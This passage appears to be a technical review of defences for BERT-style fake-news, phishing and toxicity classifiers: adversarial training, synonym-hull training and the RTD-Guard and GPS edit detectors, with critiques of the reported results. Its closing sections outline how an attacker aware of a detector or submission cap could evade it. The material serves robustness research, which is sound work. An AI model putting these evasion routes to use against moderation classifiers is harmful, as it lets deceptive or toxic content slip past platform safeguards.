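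The researcher should repeat the measurements with actual word edits and have people check that the edited articles still make the same claims. The researcher should also report changes from "fake" to "real" separately from changes from "real" to "fake", because a head that merely shifts all verdicts one way would otherwise appear to solve the problem. The comparison should use articles on which the two copies start with similar margins, because the balanced copy has lost an easy cue and will probably be less confident. That could make its verdicts easier to change even if it relies less on surface features.

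## Does training on perturbed embeddings stop word edits, and what else helps?

A developer can compute the same perturbations as an attacker and train the classifier on them. This is called adversarial training. It looks for weights θ that keep the loss low even at the worst perturbation within the budget:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

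The developer approximates the inner maximum with FGM or PGD, then adjusts the weights as in ordinary training.

In the toy classifier with fixed weights, the worst perturbation within a joint budget of 0.35 raises the loss on "officials secretly met" from 0.46 to 0.72. Training can reduce that worst-case loss by widening the margin, as ordinary training does, or by shrinking the gradient. For a transformer, the first-order estimate of the worst loss is the ordinary loss plus $\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert_2$, so adversarial training acts roughly like a penalty on large gradients.

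Sajad U P trained a phishing classifier this way. For each batch of emails, training runs the model once, computes the FGM perturbation, and runs the model again on the perturbed embeddings. It then updates the model to reduce the clean loss plus 0.5 times the loss on the perturbed emails. The paper describes this as equal weighting, but the formula gives the clean loss twice the weight.

### How larger embeddings defeat the budget

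If we multiply every embedding in the toy example by ten and divide $w$ by ten, the classifier gives every text the same score as before. But the gradient's norm falls from 1.64 to 0.16, so a perturbation of length 0.35 now lowers the score only from 0.53 to 0.47. The worst-case loss drops from 0.72 to 0.48, but "officials quietly met" still scores −0.10 and fools the classifier. Training could produce this rescaling because it reduces the loss that training minimises.

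Miyato and colleagues block it by normalising the embeddings. If $f_j$ is the frequency of word $j$ in the training texts, the model uses

$$\bar E[k]=\frac{E[k]-\mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \mu=\sum_j f_j\,E[j], \qquad \sigma^2=\sum_j f_j\,(E[j]-\mu)^2$$

with the square, the root and the division taken separately for each entry. Multiplying all the embeddings by ten also multiplies σ by ten, so the normalised embeddings stay the same and a fixed ε keeps its meaning.

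BERT has the same loophole if the developer adds the perturbation directly to the input embeddings. BERT rescales the sum of the token, position and segment vectors before its first layer, so making all three ten times larger only makes the perturbation smaller relative to them. Fine-tuning usually lasts a few epochs (passes through the training data), which is probably too few for the embeddings to grow that much.

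### Using every step to update the weights

PGD training with $K$ steps normally needs $K$ forward and backward passes to find the perturbation and one more to update the weights. Each backward pass could also give the gradient for the weights, but this version uses only the part for the embeddings. FreeLB, the multi-step method for transformers by Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, keeps both parts. It averages the weight gradients from all $K$ steps and makes one update:

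$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\frac{\eta}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\nabla_\theta L_\theta(x+\delta_t,\,y)$$

Here η is the learning rate. The average includes the early, weaker perturbations, so with three steps the strongest one contributes only a third of the update. That suits FreeLB's main purpose of improving accuracy on ordinary text. A developer who cares most about resisting attacks might prefer to train on the last perturbation alone.

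### Accuracy on unedited text

Better accuracy on ordinary text and resistance to attack are separate benefits, and a paper that shows one may not have tested the other.

Meng and colleagues used adversarial training to keep BERT from overfitting a small set of labelled claims. Their model, which picks out claims worth fact-checking, beat the best earlier models by 4.70 points of F-score. But they write that no earlier system for this task had used a transformer, so the gain combines the effects of switching to BERT and adding adversarial training.

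In *Adversarial Training for Fake News Classification*, Tariq, Mehmood and colleagues (2022) trained BERT and Longformer, a transformer for long documents, on two collections of political news, with and without perturbed embeddings. The table also includes results from two studies on related tasks.

| Texts | Model | Change from adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Random Political News | BERT | F-score up 1.25% |
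| Random Political News | Longformer | F-score up 2.05% |
| Buzzfeed Political News | BERT | F-score up 1.25% |
| Buzzfeed Political News | Longformer | F-score up 0.9% |
| Phishing emails | DistilBERT | Accuracy unchanged at 98.0% |
| Toxic comments (Jigsaw) | BERT | Accuracy up 0.1 points |
| Toxic comments (Jigsaw) | RoBERTa | Accuracy up 0.4 points |
| Toxic statements (ToxiGen) | BERT | Accuracy up 0.8 points |
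| Toxic statements (ToxiGen) | RoBERTa | Accuracy up 0.7 points |

None of the changes is negative, which is some evidence that the method helps, but they are small. The F-scores in Meng's comparison of seven ways to place the perturbation differed by 1.5 points, possibly by chance. In the toxicity study, the ordinary classifiers trained for three epochs, while the adversarially trained RoBERTa on ToxiGen came from the ninth of ten epochs, so longer training could explain its gain.

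### Misspelt phishing emails

Sajad U P also tested the phishing classifiers on emails with random character errors. One version trained with FGM at a budget of 0.01. Another trained on a set of emails in which 30% had errors of the same general kind as the test emails, affecting about 10% of their characters. A third used both methods.

| Training | No errors | 5% of characters | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
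| Ordinary | 98.0% | 94.3% | 84.2% | 54.5% |
| FGM | 98.0% | 95.8% | 87.8% | 60.5% |
| Character errors | 97.9% | 97.0% | 96.4% | 91.6% |
| Both | 98.1% | 97.3% | 97.0% | 93.2% |

FGM training helped a little at every error rate, but training on misspelt emails helped far more. At the highest error rate, the filter trained with FGM reached 60.5% accuracy. A filter that called every email legitimate would do about as well, because 60.7% of the emails are legitimate.

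The small budget may be part of the reason. If 256 tokens share a joint budget of 0.01 equally, each moves by about 0.0006. A misspelling can replace a word's embedding, which is a much larger change. The test also used random errors, while an attacker would choose the characters that hurt most, so even 93.2% doesn't show that the combined version would resist a deliberate attack.

### Training against word edits in toxic comments

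Furniturewala and Zubiaga tested FGM training against actual word replacements. They trained for ten epochs with a budget of 1.0, a hundred times the phishing study's. For comparison, they also trained classifiers on one attacked text for every three ordinary ones. All the test texts had fooled the original classifiers.

| Classifier | Original | FGM, best epoch | FGM, later epochs | Trained on attacked texts |
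|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 0.0% | 42.7% | 6–20% | 65.8% |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 0.0% | 69.0% | 12–32% | 59.1% |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 0.2% | 35.0% | 31–34% | 45.3% |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 0.0% | 38.7% | 38.4% | 58.9% |

Training on attacked texts did better than FGM in three of the four cases. Accuracy on ordinary texts rose slightly on ToxiGen but fell on Jigsaw, to 88.7% for BERT and 83.6% for RoBERTa. Both Jigsaw scores are below the 92.1% that a classifier would get by always answering "non-toxic", since only 7.9% of the comments in that test are toxic.

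The attack behind the FGM column targeted the original classifiers, and the study reports no new attack on the retrained ones. A real attacker would target the classifier now in use, so the substantial resistance apparent in that column may not extend to real attacks.

A different model can also withstand many of these edits without training on perturbed embeddings. Furniturewala and Zubiaga gave the edited texts to Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier with 8 billion parameters. It correctly classified 61% of the ToxiGen texts edited to fool BERT and 64% of those edited to fool RoBERTa, compared with 35% and 39% for the FGM-trained classifiers. But when they attacked Llama Guard 2 directly, they succeeded on 80% of texts. The gains in the table may therefore come mostly from retraining, which changed the classifier so that edits made to fool the old version no longer worked. Retraining BERT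 without FGM from a different random start, then testing it on the same edits, would show how much of the gain comes from FGM.

### Why FGM training collapsed on Jigsaw

On Jigsaw, the benefit disappeared suddenly. BERT's accuracy on attacked texts rose to 42.7% by the third epoch, then fell to 10.9% in the fourth and 6.0% in the fifth. RoBERTa's fell from 69.0% to 12.4% between its first and second epochs. Meanwhile, the training loss kept falling and accuracy on ordinary comments stayed between about 93% and 95%, so a developer has to keep testing on attacked texts to notice the collapse.

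Furniturewala and Zubiaga attribute the brittleness of Jigsaw classifiers after FGM training to the single attention head these classifiers depend on most. They argue that gradients through this head dominate the FGM perturbations, so training makes the classifiers depend on it even more. ToxiGen classifiers rely on more heads, which would explain why they stayed stable.

The study's other results only partly fit this explanation. In each model, the same head is the most vulnerable on both datasets, yet only the Jigsaw classifiers collapsed. The explanation could still hold if the collapse depends on how strongly the head affects the loss. Silencing it changes the loss on attacked texts about eight times as much on Jigsaw as on ToxiGen for BERT, and about four times as much for RoBERTa. But the study did not measure whether reliance on the head grew during FGM training, or test whether training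 without the head prevents the collapse.

The make-up of the test set suggests another explanation. Most of the attacked Jigsaw texts are harmless comments, so a model that rarely labels anything toxic does very well on them. Llama Guard 2 classified 88% to 90% of them correctly, even though it detects only about 6.5% of toxic Jigsaw comments because its definition of unsafe text doesn't cover ordinary rudeness. If FGM training made the classifiers slightly more likely to label texts toxic, their accuracy on these borderline texts could fall sharply with little effect on ordinary comments. BERT's result on ToxiGen counts against this explanation, because the attacked texts there seem to have been similarly lopsided, at about 11% toxic, and its accuracy did not collapse.

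A third possibility is that the classifiers learned to withstand only FGM's single step. Mądry and colleagues found that image classifiers trained on FGSM examples with a large perturbation budget gained no resistance to PGD. But those classifiers also did badly on ordinary images, a problem the Jigsaw classifiers did not have with ordinary comments.

Each of the three explanations calls for a different remedy or check. Training with several PGD steps should prevent the collapse if the single step causes it, and training with the head silenced should prevent it if the head does. Reporting accuracy separately for toxic and harmless texts would show whether the classifiers only shifted towards predicting "toxic".

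### Training on synonyms instead of a ball

A ball around a word's embedding may contain no other word, so training on it can spend effort on vectors that no text produces. Training on the convex hull of a synonym list limits the perturbation to weighted averages of actual replacements:

$$\delta_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,(E[s_{ij}]-E[t_i]), \qquad a_{ij}\ge0, \qquad \sum_j a_{ij}=1$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the $j$-th word on the list for token $i$, and the list includes the token itself. The developer searches for the weights $a_{ij}$ that raise the loss most, then updates the classifier as before. The toy shows what each kind of training would work on if only "secretly" may change:

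| Region around "secretly" | Lowest score inside it | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Ball of radius 0.35 | −0.02 | no word |
| Ball just large enough to reach "quietly" | −0.31 | no word |
| Hull of "secretly", "privately" and "covertly" | 0.32 | "covertly" |
| The same hull with "quietly" added | −0.10 | "quietly" |

The smaller ball doesn't contain "quietly", the replacement that fools the classifier. The larger ball does, but its worst point is much worse than any word in it, so training on it requires more stability than is needed to resist the attack. In the last hull, the worst case is "quietly". If "quietly" is missing from the list, though, hull training doesn't directly train the classifier against it.

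The point in the hull where a transformer performs worst can lie between words, so Dong and colleagues, who proposed the hull, add a term that pushes the weights on the candidate replacements towards a single word. They report that their classifiers resisted several word-replacement attacks better than classifiers trained with earlier defences, both in sentiment classification and in deciding whether one sentence follows from another. These results are better evidence of protection against synonym attacks than the FGM results, but they come from tasks other than fake news detection. A fair comparison for fake news would require training the same classifier with each method and running new attacks against each version.

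Synonym lists also miss some substitutions, because an attacker can take words from another list or from a language model, as BERT-ATTACK does. Training on synonyms can make a classifier overlook more antonym swaps, as Chen, Ji and Evans found in an experiment.

### Finding words that don't fit

A platform can also look for signs that someone has edited the text, without changing the classifier. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with ELECTRA, a public language model that was pre-trained to identify which words in ordinary sentences a second network had replaced. This training is useful because word-replacement attacks leave similar traces.

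ELECTRA gives each token a probability of being a replacement, and the detector masks the five most suspicious tokens. It then runs the classifier on both versions and calculates

$$S=\big(f(x)_c-f(x^m)_c\big)^2$$

where $c$ is the classifier's label for the submitted text $x$, $x^m$ is the masked text and $f(\cdot)_c$ is the probability of that label. The detector flags the text if $S$ is above 0.09, which corresponds to a change of 0.3 in the probability.

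In one example, an attack replaced "fraud squad chief" with "hoax battalion leiter" in a story about an email scam. The classifier's label changed from science and technology to world news, with a probability of 54%. After masking, the classifier gave science and technology a probability of 96%. That left at most 4% for world news, so $S$ was at least 0.25.

The detector doesn't need access to the classifier's weights or attacked texts to train on. With the threshold set so that it wrongly flagged 10% of unedited texts, it caught 96.3% to 100% of texts edited by four word-replacement attacks on BERT classifiers for news topics and reviews. Deleting or replacing the suspicious words worked about as well as masking them, so the important part is finding the right words.

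Zhu, Li and colleagues also compared RTD-Guard with a detector that masks the words with the largest gradients. In unedited text, those words often carry the meaning, and masking several of them causes false alarms. The words ELECTRA flags in unedited text tend to be proper nouns and rare names, which usually matter less to a sentiment classifier. They may matter more in fake news detection, where Flores and Hao found that rare names had some of the most extreme scores. Headlines are another likely problem, because masking five of eleven tokens could change the classifier's prediction even when the headline is unedited. *RTD-Guard* has no test on fake news that would settle either point.

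### Measuring how far the representation moves

Tuck and Verma (2026), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, look for instability in the model's internal representation of a text. GPS ranks the words by the size of their gradients and masks the top 20 one at a time. After each masking, it measures how far the average of the top-layer vectors has turned:

$$s_k = 1-\cos\big(e(x),\,e(x\text{ with word }k\text{ masked})\big)$$

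A small recurrent network then processes these distances in word order, together with the gradient sizes, and predicts whether the text was attacked. It must be trained on labelled examples of attacked and unattacked texts.

On average, masking a word moved the representation by 0.028 in attacked texts and 0.014 in unattacked ones. The ratio was almost the same when Tuck and Verma masked words at random, so the attack seems to make the whole text less stable, including words the attacker didn't change. Choosing words by gradient still helped the detector in every setting they tested, probably because this gives it more information about the edited words.

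The paper advertises an accuracy above 85%. The results for gradient ranking vary a good deal by attack:

| Attack | Accuracy of GPS |
|---|---|
| DeepWordBug (character edits) | 89.5–96.8% |
| TextFooler | 85.9–91.9% |
| BERT-ATTACK | 75.5–87.0% |

Five of the six BERT-ATTACK results are below 85%. BERT-ATTACK picks words that fit the context, which may be why its edits disturb the representation less.

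GPS worked almost as well on film reviews after training on Yelp reviews, but it didn't always work on attacks it hadn't been trained on. A detector trained on DeepWordBug's character edits had an F-score of 0.943 on that attack but only 0.649 on BERT-ATTACK. Flagging every text would score 0.667 on a test with equal numbers of attacked and unaltered texts. Training on BERT-ATTACK and testing on DeepWordBug worked much better, with an F-score of 0.862.

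### False alarms and attackers who know the detector

Accuracy alone doesn't show how often GPS flags honest texts. In an extended version of the paper, Tuck and Verma (2025) give precision and recall for a variant that ranks words by a slower gradient method. These figures imply false-alarm rates of 19% to 27% on news items, assuming half the test texts were honest. The setting that caught the most attacks, 92%, also had the most false alarms.

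Even the 10% false-alarm rate used in the RTD-Guard tests is high for a platform. Suppose someone has edited 100 of 10,000 posts to fool the filter. At that rate, a detector that catches 98% of the edited posts flags 98 of them along with 990 unedited ones. About nine in ten flagged posts are unedited, so the platform could send flagged posts for human review but could hardly justify blocking them automatically. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more attacks.

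Neither paper tests an attacker who knows about the detector. ELECTRA is public, so an attacker could run it on every candidate text and keep only the replacements it classifies as original. Against GPS, an attacker with a similar model could prefer edits that leave the representation stable. The closest test in *RTD-Guard* uses a version of TextFooler with stricter rules for grammar and fluency. On news items, a detector that looks for improbable wording caught 69.5% of ordinary TextFooler edits but only 31.4% of the stricter ones, while RTD-Guard caught all of the stricter ones. This is encouraging, but those edits were not designed to get past ELECTRA. Adding that requirement might defeat the detector, or it might leave the attacker with too few usable words.

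Rewriting a whole article with a language model could avoid both detectors more easily. A fluent rewrite has few words that look out of place, so ELECTRA might find nothing useful to mask. *RTD-Guard* leaves out sentence-level attacks on the grounds that they rarely succeed and preserve meaning poorly, but TREPAT's results on articles call that into question.

Capping the number of submissions to the classifier is a defence that doesn't depend on how the edited text reads. In tests by Przybyła and colleagues, a cap stopped BERT-ATTACK on news articles. It does less against TREPAT, or against an attacker who prepares the edits on substitute models, as SEP-Attack does.
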